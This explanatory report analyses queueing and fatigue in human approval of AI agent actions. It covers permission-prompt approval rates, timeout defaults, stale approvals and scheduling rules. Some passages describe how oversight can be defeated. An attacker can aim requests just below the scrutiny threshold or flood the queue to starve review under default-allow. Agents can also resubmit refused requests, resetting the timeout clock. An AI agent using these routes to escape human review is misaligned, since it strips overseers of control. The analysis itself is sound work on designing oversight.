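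The reward also grows as the queue gets busier. At 17 quick requests an hour, the same five-minute cut lowers the average wait from 137 minutes to 21. A manager who judges reviewers by waiting times would consider this a large success.

Shorter reviews also miss more errors. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each further minute of review finds a fixed share of the errors still left, so that the share surviving a review of r hours is

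e^(−κ × r)

where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. (They also allow for errors that no amount of review would catch.) Suppose κ is 6 per hour. Then 14 percent of errors survive a 20-minute review and 22 percent survive a 15-minute one.

If one long request in twenty contains a harmful error, the reviewer receives about one harmful request every two days. Cutting reviews from 20 minutes to 15 means that an error gets through every nine working days instead of every 15. The shorter reviews reduce waits the same day, while the additional errors appear about once every five weeks, possibly in another team's incident reports.

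Real reviews may not follow this smooth curve. The last five minutes might add nothing, or the reviewer might use them to check whether a backup exists. A company can find out only by recording how errors relate to review time, which could take years with so few errors.

### When quicker tasks make the line longer

An error that reviewers miss may come back to them as repair work. Bartolucci and Vivo built their model around this possibility. In it, tasks arrive at random at a team, which either does each one by hand or checks an AI draft. An approval queue resembles checking drafts, because the reviewer judges a proposal instead of doing the work.

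In the main example, a task done by hand takes one hour on average, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but in 15 percent of cases the check misses an error, which later takes the team an average of 2 hours 20 minutes to repair. Counting repairs, the AI route takes 0.85 hours per task on average. It saves 15 percent of the team's time, but the time per task varies far more. The measure of variability in the Pollaczek-Khinchine formula, c², is 1.25 instead of 0.10.

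Their formula gives these average waits before work on a task begins:

| Tasks per hour | By hand | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.7 | 77 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 0.9 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 1.0 | No limit | 5.4 hours |

Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, AI reduces the average time per task but lengthens the average wait, because an occasional long repair holds up everything behind it. Above that rate, the team working by hand is so close to overload that the 15 percent cut in average task time matters more than the added variability. Bartolucci and Vivo call the gap between faster tasks and longer waits the "variance wedge".

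The effect is smaller than the table suggests because the figures leave out the time spent on the task itself, which is shorter with AI. With that time included, the AI route in this example is at worst little more than a minute slower, and at many arrival rates it is faster. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured. In a real organisation, the result would depend on how often errors return and how long they take to fix.

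If the time spent checking each draft is fixed, the wait either keeps falling or keeps rising as AI's share of tasks grows from none to all. Using AI for only some tasks therefore never gives a shorter wait than both extremes. But a team that cannot keep up by hand needs to use AI for a minimum share of its tasks. If 1.1 tasks arrive an hour, that minimum is 61 percent.

Rare repairs can also cause most of the waiting in the example's approval queue. Suppose each error that gets past a long review later takes the reviewer four hours to repair. With 20-minute reviews, a repair is needed only once every 15 working days and adds 0.03 to the load, but the average wait when requests are handled in order of arrival rises from 45 minutes to about two hours. With 15-minute reviews there are more repairs, but the average wait is about one hour, so hurrying still shortens the queue even when the same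 person has to make the repairs.

### Why a congested reviewer checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo next let the reviewer decide how long to spend on each output. As described earlier, the best policy in their model is to skip outputs whose risk is below a threshold, which is

θ ÷ (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time and K is the cost of missing an error.

The new step is to calculate θ from the queue. An extra minute spent on one output delays every task behind it, and the delay is greater when the team is busy. Bartolucci and Vivo set θ equal to the loss from this added waiting. θ determines how much the reviewer checks, which in turn determines how busy the reviewer is, so they look for a value of θ consistent with the congestion it produces.

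They compare an ordinary mix of outputs with one in which risky outputs are more common. Tasks arrive at the same rate in both. The checking times below follow from their formula.

| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewer time, θ | 0.43 | 1.32 |
| Risk below which the reviewer skips the check | 11 percent | 33 percent |
| Check of an output with a 25 percent risk of error | 26 minutes | None |
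| Check of an output with a 40 percent risk of error | 40 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Average wait | 45 minutes | 106 minutes |

When more outputs are risky, more of them need a long check, so the team has less time to spare. The reviewer then passes some outputs without checking them, including ones that would previously have received nearly half an hour of checking. In an approval queue, this would mean approving requests unread, so holding each action until someone approved it would add little protection.

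The reviewer in this model checks less because doing so minimises the total cost that the model counts, not because of tiredness or carelessness. Whether that is a good policy depends on the cost of a missed error. In this example, one missed error costs as much as one task waiting four hours, which is far too low for a request to delete a customer database. With a realistic cost, the reviewer would want to check much more, which might require more reviewers or a limit on how many requests enter the queue.

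An attacker could also exploit the threshold to get a harmful request approved. Bartolucci and Vivo note that attackers who learn which cases receive little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold, and they suggest making part of the inspection random.

### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93 percent earlier in 2026 and 97 percent in August. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't agree to everything out of habit.

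A high approval rate does not by itself show careless reviewing. If only 3 percent of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent. To tell careless reviewing from careful reviewing, someone has to plant requests that should be refused and count how many reviewers notice.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a dangerous command. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

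Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect fatigue, or the people who reach a fiftieth prompt may be the ones who click fastest. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. Anthropic was also promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. Even so, the low refusal rate early in a session suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

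Developers describe similar habits in surveys. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code (61 percent) than among the rest (67 percent). Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others did for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

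The percentages come from volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so they may not apply to developers in general. People who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to wave through destructive commands or access to secrets, which suggests a remedy. Wu and colleagues think inspection helped because the changes gave people something concrete to check.

Users also avoid reviews by changing the settings. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval. Another 31 involved prompts that displayed a command but not its effect on the user's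 files.

When people skip checks in this way, the load on the official queue falls. A dashboard would record an improvement because these requests are no longer counted, even though they are no safer than before.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. It warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want. If a company automatically allowed any type of action its reviewers always approved, it could permanently allow actions they had approved only because they were tired.

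The same paper points out that agents look for another way to reach their goal after a refusal, so refusals can add to the queue. Suppose the reviewer in the example refuses one request in ten, and the agent answers each refusal with an alternative that takes equally long to review and is just as likely to be refused. Arrivals rise by a ninth, which raises the load from 0.9 to 1. The careful reviewer's backlog would grow without limit, and they would appear slower than a reviewer who approved everything and kept the load at 0.9.

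### Simulated fatigue

Sending more actions to a person could make a system less safe if every additional request tires the reviewer. Turan (2026) explored this possibility in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

Software scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically and the rest went to a reviewer, so a lower threshold meant more reviews. The reviewer was also simulated, and Turan assumed that they make no mistakes on the first C reviews, where C is their capacity, and that their reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20 percent.

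An action counted as dangerous if Turan had labelled it as needing approval or needing to be blocked. A dangerous action got through if the software allowed it or the simulated reviewer missed it.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64 percent | 56 percent | 69 percent |
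| 25 reviews | 64 percent | 42 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 reviews | 72 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |

In each case, the reviewer caught more problems when given less to review. In the same simulation, deliberately overloading the reviewer with harmless requests made it easier for a harmful one to get through, and sending fewer routine actions for review delayed this effect.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no human reviewer took part. The simulated reviewer also never rests. With 125 actions and a capacity of 25, reviewing everything means most reviews happen after reliability has begun to fall, so some loss is built in. Two-thirds of the simulated actions counted as dangerous, whereas users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of what they see. The best shares in the table are therefore no guide to how many actions a real company should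 send for review.

Turan also tested the labels without human raters, by having a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. This suggests that "risky" has no single agreed meaning, but human reviewers may disagree differently from three versions of a model.

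Turan's assumed curve for a reviewer starts at 100 percent and declines to 20. As a rough comparison, the testers in Anthropic's test started at about 17 percent and declined to 5. If real reviewers resemble those testers, reducing the number of prompts would protect much less than the simulation implies, because even a fresh reviewer misses most of what matters.

With fatigue, the order of review would also affect accuracy, as well as waiting time. At 16.2 requests an hour, the accuracy of a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would start to fall after about an hour and a half and reach its lowest point after four hours. Reviewing quick requests first makes long ones wait an average of 45 minutes longer than reviewing in order of arrival, and the reviewer completes about 12 other reviews in that time. On Turan's curve, those extra reviews could lower the chance of catching a dangerous long request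 by up to 24 percentage points. A break before the long reviews might help more than a different scheduling rule.

Other evidence gives little support for relying on fewer prompts alone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several policies for when to ask a person and found that their ranking changed with the assumed strength of fatigue. It concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the ones that matter.

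Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on those that a language model had not already allowed. A third first wrote rules for which kinds of action to allow, which to block and which to refer to them for a decision.

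| Group | Average number of prompts | Share of excessive actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40 percent |
| Model decided some | 10.0 | 46 percent |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 67 percent |

The people who saw the most prompts were the most careful. Those who wrote rules mostly chose to be asked about actions, and then approved them. The comparison is limited because the rule-writers saw an action only if their own rules sent it to them, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so the results are weak evidence of how reviewers behave in the sixth hour of a shift. But even the most careful group approved two in five of the actions it should have refused, with no backlog and little time to get tired.

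## Overload, timeouts and what happens to undecided requests

If 21 quick requests and 1.2 long ones arrive every hour, the reviewer in the example gets 66 minutes of work an hour. No scheduling rule can fit that into 60 minutes. Unless the reviewer hurries, six minutes' worth of requests goes undecided every hour, and the scheduling rule only determines which ones. Someone has to refuse those requests, close them, let them run unreviewed or leave them waiting.

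### Where the excess goes

The table shows what is left over from an eight-hour day at this load of 1.1.

| Rule | Quick requests left over | Long requests left over | Work left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 15.3 | 0.9 | 48 minutes |
| Quick requests first | 0 | 2.4 | 48 minutes |
| Long requests first | 24 | 0 | 48 minutes |

Reviewing quick requests first leaves 2.4 requests undecided a day instead of 24, so a manager who counts undecided requests would prefer it. But the requests it leaves undecided are all long ones, which are riskier.

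In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) proposes a way to check an AI agent's action just before it runs, and reaches the same conclusion about ordering. If demand stays above capacity, the operator has to add capacity or restrict what enters the queue.

Reviewers can also handle the excess requests by hurrying, but then they miss more errors. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

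### What a timeout does to a starved class

Suppose the reviewer takes quick requests first and every request expires after four hours. In an eight-hour day at a load of 1.1, 9.6 long requests arrive, the reviewer gets to 7.2 of them, and 2.4 expire. Expiry stops the backlog from growing, and the system's default determines what happens to the 2.4 expired requests.

| When time runs out | The 2.4 long requests | Effect on the records |
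|---|---|---|
| Deny | Do not run | 2.4 more refusals a day |
| Allow | Run unreviewed | 2.4 more approvals a day |
| Close undecided | Do not run | 2.4 more expired requests a day |
| Escalate | Go to another person | 2.4 later decisions a day |
| No timeout | Stay in line | A backlog that grows by 2.4 a day |

At 30 quick requests an hour, no long requests are reviewed, and the default decides all 9.6 of them a day. Default-deny then in effect bans long requests, though nobody decided to ban them, while default-allow exempts them all from review.

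Default-deny is hard to notice because a refusal by timeout can look like a reviewer's decision. The requester may conclude that the company forbids the action and stop asking. An AI agent may submit the request again, which restarts the clock. With a four-hour timeout, the oldest request in the queue then never appears more than four hours old, even if the agent has been trying for three weeks.

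Default-allow gives attackers a reason to overload the queue. Someone who controls one agent could have it send 15 extra harmless quick requests an hour, which is enough to starve the long class. A harmful long request would then run after four hours without anyone opening it. The attacker wouldn't need to deceive the reviewer or the sorting software.

Missed cases are at particular risk under default-allow. When the reviewer took recognised long requests first and then the shortest routine ones, missed cases waited 5.4 hours on average at a load of only 0.9, so a four-hour limit would let many of them run without review.

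Closing an undecided request as expired stops the action, as a denial would, but records that nobody reviewed it. A manager can then count the expired requests in each class, and that number is a direct sign of starvation.

Escalation is the only one of these outcomes that lets people decide more requests, because it adds a second person's time. At a load of 1.1, that person needs 48 minutes a day for the expired requests, or more than three hours if the long class starves completely. A manager who is already busy would probably build up a second backlog, and every escalated request has already waited four hours before it reaches the manager.

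Without a timeout, starved requests stay visible in the queue, but they can become outdated. A reviewer who finally opens one may be judging a plan that no longer makes sense.

Some requests also time out even when the reviewer has enough time overall. At the original load of 0.9, roughly 8 percent of long requests would wait more than four hours if the reviewer took quick requests first, compared with fewer than 1 percent if the reviewer took requests in order of arrival.

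### What approval tools do when nobody answers

Approval tools differ in how long they wait for a decision and what they do if none comes. *waitForApproval*, from the search and security software company Elastic, describes a step that pauses an automated workflow for up to 24 hours and then fails. Agno is a framework for building AI agents. According to its *Timeout*, a request has no time limit unless the developer sets one. The developer also chooses whether an expired request counts as approved, skips the step or cancels the workflow.

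Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes approvals that can stay open for months or years, with the developer's code handling any timeout. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* is a sample program that gives the reviewer five minutes to respond by default. The agent software OpenClaw has a setting for when a command needs approval but the software can't reach a screen on which to ask for it.

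| Tool | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic | 24 hours by default | The step fails |
| Agno | None by default | Approve, skip or cancel, as the developer chose |
| Apache Airflow, general approval step | None by default | A preset answer applies, or the task fails if there is none |
| Apache Airflow, review of an agent's output | None by default | The task fails |
| Cloudflare | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
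| Temporal, sample program | 5 minutes by default | The workflow ends with a timeout result |
| OpenClaw | Applies when no approval screen is reachable | Denies the command by default |

None of these tools approves an unanswered request unless someone configures it to. Several wait indefinitely by default, so a team that never considers timeouts may end up with no limit on waits.

Developers can easily set up default-allow, though. Agno recommends automatic approval when the output is low-risk and delay would cause problems, and cancellation when the step is critical. In its first example, an agent drafts an email, the draft counts as approved after five minutes, and another agent sends it. That may be fine for an email about a team lunch when one person is watching, but five minutes is very short in a busy queue. In the example queue, quick requests wait nine minutes on average even when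 the reviewer takes them first.

Agno also has no background timer. It checks the deadline only when a program resumes the workflow, so a request with a five-minute limit can stay paused for days if nothing resumes it.

In Apache Airflow, the preset answer to a request that times out can be either approval or rejection. According to Astronomer, a company that offers Airflow as a service, Airflow then counts the task as successful. A dashboard of successful tasks would therefore include tasks that no person answered.

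When a review of an agent's output times out in Apache Airflow, the usual rules for retrying failed tasks apply, so the request may return to the queue. If the developer has turned on progress saving, the retry shows the reviewer the first unanswered version. This preserves the request, but the timeout has not reduced the reviewer's workload.

Two of Cloudflare's code examples leave escalation unfinished. When an approval expires, one reports "escalating to manager" and then stops with an error, so a developer who copied it would still have to write the escalation. The other schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24, but these steps only write a line to a log.

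AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends that if an approver doesn't respond, low-risk changes go through automatically and higher-risk ones go to a backup approver. The guidance covers changes to agents, such as new tools or reworded instructions, rather than the actions agents propose. The stated reason is that people tend to bypass or forget a request that waits several days for someone who is away, and this applies to proposed actions too.

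AWS recommends a timeout that ends agent sessions waiting for a user's answer, and alerts for repeated timeouts. These alerts should count timeouts for each class separately.

### When denial is unsafe

Denying or closing an expired request is safe only if leaving the action undone does no harm. In the example in Elastic's documentation, a person must approve disconnecting a computer from the network after a security alert. If nobody answers within 24 hours, the step fails and the computer stays connected. The same problem arises with a request to revoke a stolen password, install a security fix or shut down a malfunctioning agent.

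The better default is the one with the lower expected harm. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, H the harm if a wrong action runs, and D the harm if a right action doesn't run. Allowing the action has an expected harm of p × H, and denying it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × D. The next table uses invented figures for three actions.

| Action | p | H | D | Expected harm if allowed | Expected harm if denied |
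|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an infected computer | 20 percent | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Change the live customer database | 5 percent | 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 0.95 |
| Block an account after a suspicious payment | 40 percent | 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Disconnecting the computer is the better default even though it is four times as likely to be wrong as the database change. If the disconnection is a mistake, someone loses a few hours of work, and an administrator can reverse it.

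Allowing protective actions by default is risky because an attacker who could trigger false alarms might get the system to disconnect every computer in the company. A team can reduce this risk by letting only a few such actions run without approval, and by having each one reverse itself after an hour unless a person confirms it. Fixed rules should determine which actions qualify, because an agent could describe almost any action as protective.

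It is usually better to avoid reaching the timeout. In the example, urgent requests in a small top-priority class wait 4.5 minutes on average. If even that is too long, the action could run immediately and a person could review it afterwards.

### Comparing the wait with a deadline

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a software architecture that enforces rules on AI agents while they run. One type of rule pauses an action and sends it to a person. Besanson argues that one can calculate whether such oversight is effective by comparing the average wait with the action's reversibility window.

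For several reviewers who share one queue, the paper uses the standard Erlang-C model:

W = P ÷ (c × μ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of requests each can review per hour, λ is the number that arrive per hour, and P is the probability that a new request has to wait. For a single reviewer, P equals the load. In the example, μ is 18 and λ is 16.2, so the average wait is 0.9 ÷ (18 − 16.2) = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

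The correct figure for the example is 45 minutes, because its review times vary more than they would under the model's exponential distribution. A company with similarly variable review times could underestimate how many reviewers it needs if it used this model.

In the paper's worked example, when an agent tries to place a purchase order of €50,000 or more, the software holds the order for up to 600 seconds and notifies the purchasing managers. If a manager approves, the order goes ahead. If a manager refuses, the agent makes a new plan. If nobody decides in time, the software denies the order.

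The next table applies the paper's model to a ten-minute limit. Each reviewer has a load of 0.9 and takes 3⅓ minutes per request on average. The last column gives the share of requests that the software denies because no reviewer has started reviewing them within ten minutes.

| Reviewers sharing the queue | Requests per hour | Average wait without a timeout | Denied with a ten-minute timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
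| 1 | 16.2 | 30 minutes | 17 percent |
| 2 | 32.4 | 14 minutes | 8 percent |
| 3 | 48.6 | 9 minutes | 5 percent |
| 4 | 64.8 | 7 minutes | 3 percent |

With three reviewers, the average wait is below ten minutes, which passes the test, but the software would still deny about 18 unopened requests in an eight-hour day. A limit on the share of requests that expire would be a better test than the average wait. Spare capacity helps more than team size. If two reviewers shared the original 16.2 requests an hour, the average wait would be under a minute and fewer than 1 percent of requests would expire.

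The comparison is also useful only when made separately for each class of request. When a single reviewer takes quick requests first, the quick requests pass the ten-minute test and the long ones fail it.

The ten-minute limit in the purchase-order example covers the review as well as the wait, because the decision has to arrive in time. The software would therefore deny every request that takes 20 minutes to review, even if the reviewer started at once. Reviewers could prevent this only by deciding before they had finished reading.

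If the average wait exceeds the window, Besanson's options are to add reviewers, block that type of action outright, deny it by default, or "tighten" the rule that sends actions to a person. The last option is ambiguous, because Besanson also explains that a tighter rule sends more actions to reviewers, which lengthens the wait. Tightening the rule would help only if it sent requests to reviewers earlier without adding many more.

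Besanson requires default-deny whenever no reviewer can respond within the window. With default-allow, a busy period would eliminate human approval, because every action that needed it would eventually run anyway. This argument is convincing for purchase orders, which can usually be resubmitted after a denial. The paper makes no exception for protective actions, for which denial may do more harm.

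The reversibility window is also an odd limit for an action that hasn't run yet, since there is nothing to undo. For a held purchase order, the 600 seconds measure how long the business is willing to wait. The window matters more in another case the paper covers, in which an action has already run when software sends it to a person. Denying that action can stop the agent's next step, but someone still has to undo what has already happened.

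### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Besanson presents default-deny as a way to meet Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to decide not to use it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

The provisions Besanson quotes set no time limit and no default for undecided requests. In the purchase-order example, the company using the system chooses the €50,000 threshold and the 600 seconds, with legal advice. Besanson infers from the word "effectively" that reviewers must be available when requests arrive. This reading is reasonable, but Besanson acknowledges that legal scholars disagree about how to turn the law's text into operational duties.

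Article 14 may not cover the example. Besanson's list of the Act's high-risk categories includes critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not ordinary company purchasing.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

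*Flow-by-Flow* identifies a broader gap in oversight laws, which specify what reviewers must do but not how the number of reviewers should keep up with the amount of work. A company could give its reviewers every power that Article 14 mentions and still leave them no time to use them.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval can be correct when the reviewer gives it but wrong by the time the action runs. Suppose a reviewer approves an agent's database change at 10:30 and the agent carries it out at noon. In between, another team may have altered the same table, or the agent may have lost its permission to make the change.

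Wang's design makes each approval short-lived and valid for one exact action. When the action is ready to run, a software gate rebuilds the request and compares it with what the approver signed. The gate also checks that the approval hasn't expired or been used before, and that the relevant policy and permissions haven't changed. Changing the recipient, file or amount requires a new approval.

To test the checks, Wang wrote 1,460 artificial requests, 1,360 of which the gate should have stopped. With all checks on, none of the 1,360 got through. When Wang turned off the checks for whether policy, permissions and other facts were still current, 240 did. The test didn't measure how often real approvals go stale.

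Testing also showed that the gate read the clock before waiting for access to its database, so an approval could expire during the wait and still count as valid. Wang corrected this by reading the clock after the wait. A human approval queue has the same problem on a larger scale, because a check made when a request joins the queue may no longer hold hours later.

The gate compares an approval with its own stored copy of the facts. If that copy is out of date, a stale approval can still pass. The approver in Wang's tests was a program, so the tests did not measure how people handle repeated requests.

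Rechecking adds work when it sends a request back to the reviewer. Suppose one in ten long approvals in the example goes stale, including those from repeat reviews, and each needs another 20-minute review. The load rises from 0.9 to 0.94, and the average wait when requests are reviewed in order of arrival roughly doubles, from 45 minutes to 89. Longer waits give more approvals time to go stale. If one in five went stale, the load would reach 1 and the average wait would grow without limit.

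Wang proposes that a request that can't meet its deadline should be deferred with notice to the requester, rejected, or passed to someone else, and that an expired request should never be treated as approved. Wang did not build or test this part of the design.

### Limiting what enters the queue

Refusing a request on arrival lets the requester do something else at once instead of waiting for a timeout. Queueing theorists call such refusals admission control. At a load of 1.1, turning away three quick requests an hour would bring the load down to 1, and turning away six would restore the original 0.9.

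*Flow-by-Flow* explains why hiring may not be enough in the long run. If review work grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. With work growing 30 percent a year and capacity otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years, and cutting the work by 95 percent delays it by 11.4 years.

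The paper therefore favours slowing the growth itself. Under its formula, the best first step in the example depends on how much time is left.

| Change | Time until the load reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| None, work grows 30 percent a year | 5 months |
| Growth slows to 15 percent | 9 months |
| A second reviewer joins | 3 years |
| Both | 5.7 years |

At a load of 0.9, slower growth alone adds only four months. The company needs a second reviewer first, and slower growth then almost doubles the time that reviewer adds.

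*Flow-by-Flow* also proposes a cap on the total time reviewers spend on reviews. An organisation would compare past workloads with error rates, set the cap below the point where errors begin to rise, and plant errors regularly to check that reviewers still find them. Work that doesn't fit under the cap carries over to the next period.

The cap limits how much reviewers work, but it does not limit the backlog. If the reviewer in the example stops after 54 minutes of reviews an hour while 66 minutes of work keeps arriving, the backlog grows by 12 minutes an hour, twice as fast as without the cap. The paper proves that the backlog stays bounded only if the organisation also limits what it admits. If demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the share of requests it admits has to shrink towards zero.

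*Flow-by-Flow* proposes a way to limit admissions without judging content. Submissions would be scored by features that software can count, such as the number of claims in a patent application, and anyone who exceeded the normal allowance would have to spend their own time waiting for each extra submission. In a simulation with assumed inputs, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. This advantage disappeared in most runs if the scheme's effect faded within about six years.

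The paper concerns patent offices, courts and journals, which must accept submissions from the public. A company can limit its own agents more directly, for example by allowing each agent only two open requests at a time. But such a limit applies equally to harmless and urgent requests, so it still matters which ones are admitted.

### Choosing what to review and in what order

In content moderation, people can review only a small fraction of posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook for the second quarter of 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is four million posts a month per reviewer. A reviewer working 160 hours a month would have about a seventh of a second for each post.

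Platforms commonly use software to estimate how harmful a post is, and send posts in the uncertain middle range to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng criticise the use of fixed thresholds to set this range. Too many posts fall within it on a busy day, so the queue grows. When fewer posts arrive, reviewers have time to spare while the software makes mistakes they could have caught.

Their rule, BACID, makes three linked decisions:

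1. The software chooses a default for each post, keeping it or removing it, whichever has the lower expected harm.
2. It sends the post to a person if the expected harm that remains under that default, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
3. When a reviewer becomes free, the next post comes from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how hard that type is to review.

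The same idea applies to the three actions in the table of expected harms. With the better default, the expected harm is 0.2 for disconnecting the computer, 0.95 for the database change and 4 for blocking the account. With a weight of one, the software would send an account block to the reviewer if fewer than four requests were waiting. It would send a database change only if no other request was waiting, and otherwise deny it at once. The reviewer would spend most of their time on account blocks, for which neither default is good.

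A dangerous action can therefore rank low for review if denying it would do little harm. This differs from AWS's tiers, which send every high-risk action to a person. The ranking also depends on good estimates of harm. If the software wrongly classifies a request as harmless, the request could run without anyone seeing it.

Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how far BACID's average loss can exceed that of an idealised plan with the same reviewer capacity. The limit grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. If posts stayed in view four times as long, the limit would double, whereas the excess loss from using only software or only people could quadruple. The proof holds even when arrivals and the number of reviewers fluctuate. It assumes that reviewers always identify a post's true harm, but the testers of Claude Code's permission prompts fell far short of that accuracy.

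BACID can starve admitted posts of review, because it may repeatedly choose types with several posts in line over a rare type with only one. It limits the harm by giving every post a sensible default and sending fewer posts to reviewers when the line is long.

One version of the rule learns from reviewers' decisions and adds a protected queue. When it is too uncertain which default is right for a type of post, the software puts one post of that type in this queue. Reviewers take posts from it first, but it holds only one at a time, so the extra reviews use little capacity. In an approval queue, this would provide some data on kinds of request that reviewers would otherwise never open.

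## Rules that put a bound on waiting

Aging, deadlines and maximum waits all stop a reviewer from passing over a request indefinitely, but in overload they let waits grow in every class. Reserved capacity gives each class a share of the reviewer's time, so it can keep a class's wait stable even in overload if the class needs less than its share.

### Aging

*A delay dependent queue discipline* (Kleinrock, 1964) proposes a simple version of aging. Every request starts with a priority of zero and gains priority at a constant rate that depends on its class. When the reviewer becomes free, they take the request with the highest priority.

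Suppose quick requests gain two priority points a minute and long ones gain one. A long request that has waited 60 minutes then has the same priority as a quick one that has waited 30, so it goes ahead of any quick request that arrived in the last half hour.

A long request can't overtake anything, so it waits for all the work present when it arrives, which averages 45 minutes. It also waits for the quick requests that overtake it. At half the rate, these are the ones that arrive during the first half of its wait. Since quick requests have a load of 0.5,

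W = 45 + 0.5 × 0.5 × W

and therefore W = 60 minutes, down from 90 under strict priority. By the conservation law, the wait for quick requests rises from 9 minutes to 33.

For any two classes, the averages are

W(low) = F ÷ (1 − a × (1 − g))

W(high) = W(low) × (1 − load × (1 − g))

where F is the average wait in order of arrival, a is the load of the favoured class, and g is the lower class's rate of gaining priority divided by the favoured class's rate. Kleinrock and Finkelstein (1967), in *Time Dependent Priority Queues*, give these formulas for exponentially distributed review times. Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2014), in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*, allow any distribution, so the result also holds for the fixed review times in the example.

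| Long requests' rate relative to quick ones | Quick requests wait | Long requests wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict priority) | 9 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 1/4 | 23 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1/2 | 33 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 3/4 | 40 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 1 (order of arrival) | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Priority could also grow with the square or another power of the wait. Kleinrock and Finkelstein proved that any such rule puts requests in the same order as a constant-rate rule with suitable rates, so a team gains nothing from the more complicated rule. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) studies a different variant, in which the lower class gains priority only after a fixed wait.

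With aging, two agents can no longer starve the long request by sending one quick request after another. Their requests never wait more than about two minutes, so the long request moves ahead of them after waiting about four minutes.

A queue's average wait may not show whether it meets its targets, so Stanford and colleagues calculated the full range of waits for an emergency department with a load of 0.8. The targets were to start treating 85 percent of "less urgent" patients within an hour and 80 percent of "not urgent" patients within two hours. The department met both targets if "not urgent" patients gained priority at any rate up to almost half that of "less urgent" patients. With 12.5 percent more arrivals, no rate met both targets.

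### What aging costs in a busy queue

As the load approaches 1, aging takes away most of the favoured class's advantage. The next table compares strict priority for quick requests with aging in which long requests gain priority at half the rate of quick ones.

| Quick arrivals per hour | Quick, strict | Quick, aging | Long, strict | Long, aging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.5 hours | 1.0 hours |
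| 16 | 10 minutes | 49 minutes | 2.4 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 17 | 11 minutes | 99 minutes | 5.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 18 | 12 minutes | No limit | No limit | No limit |

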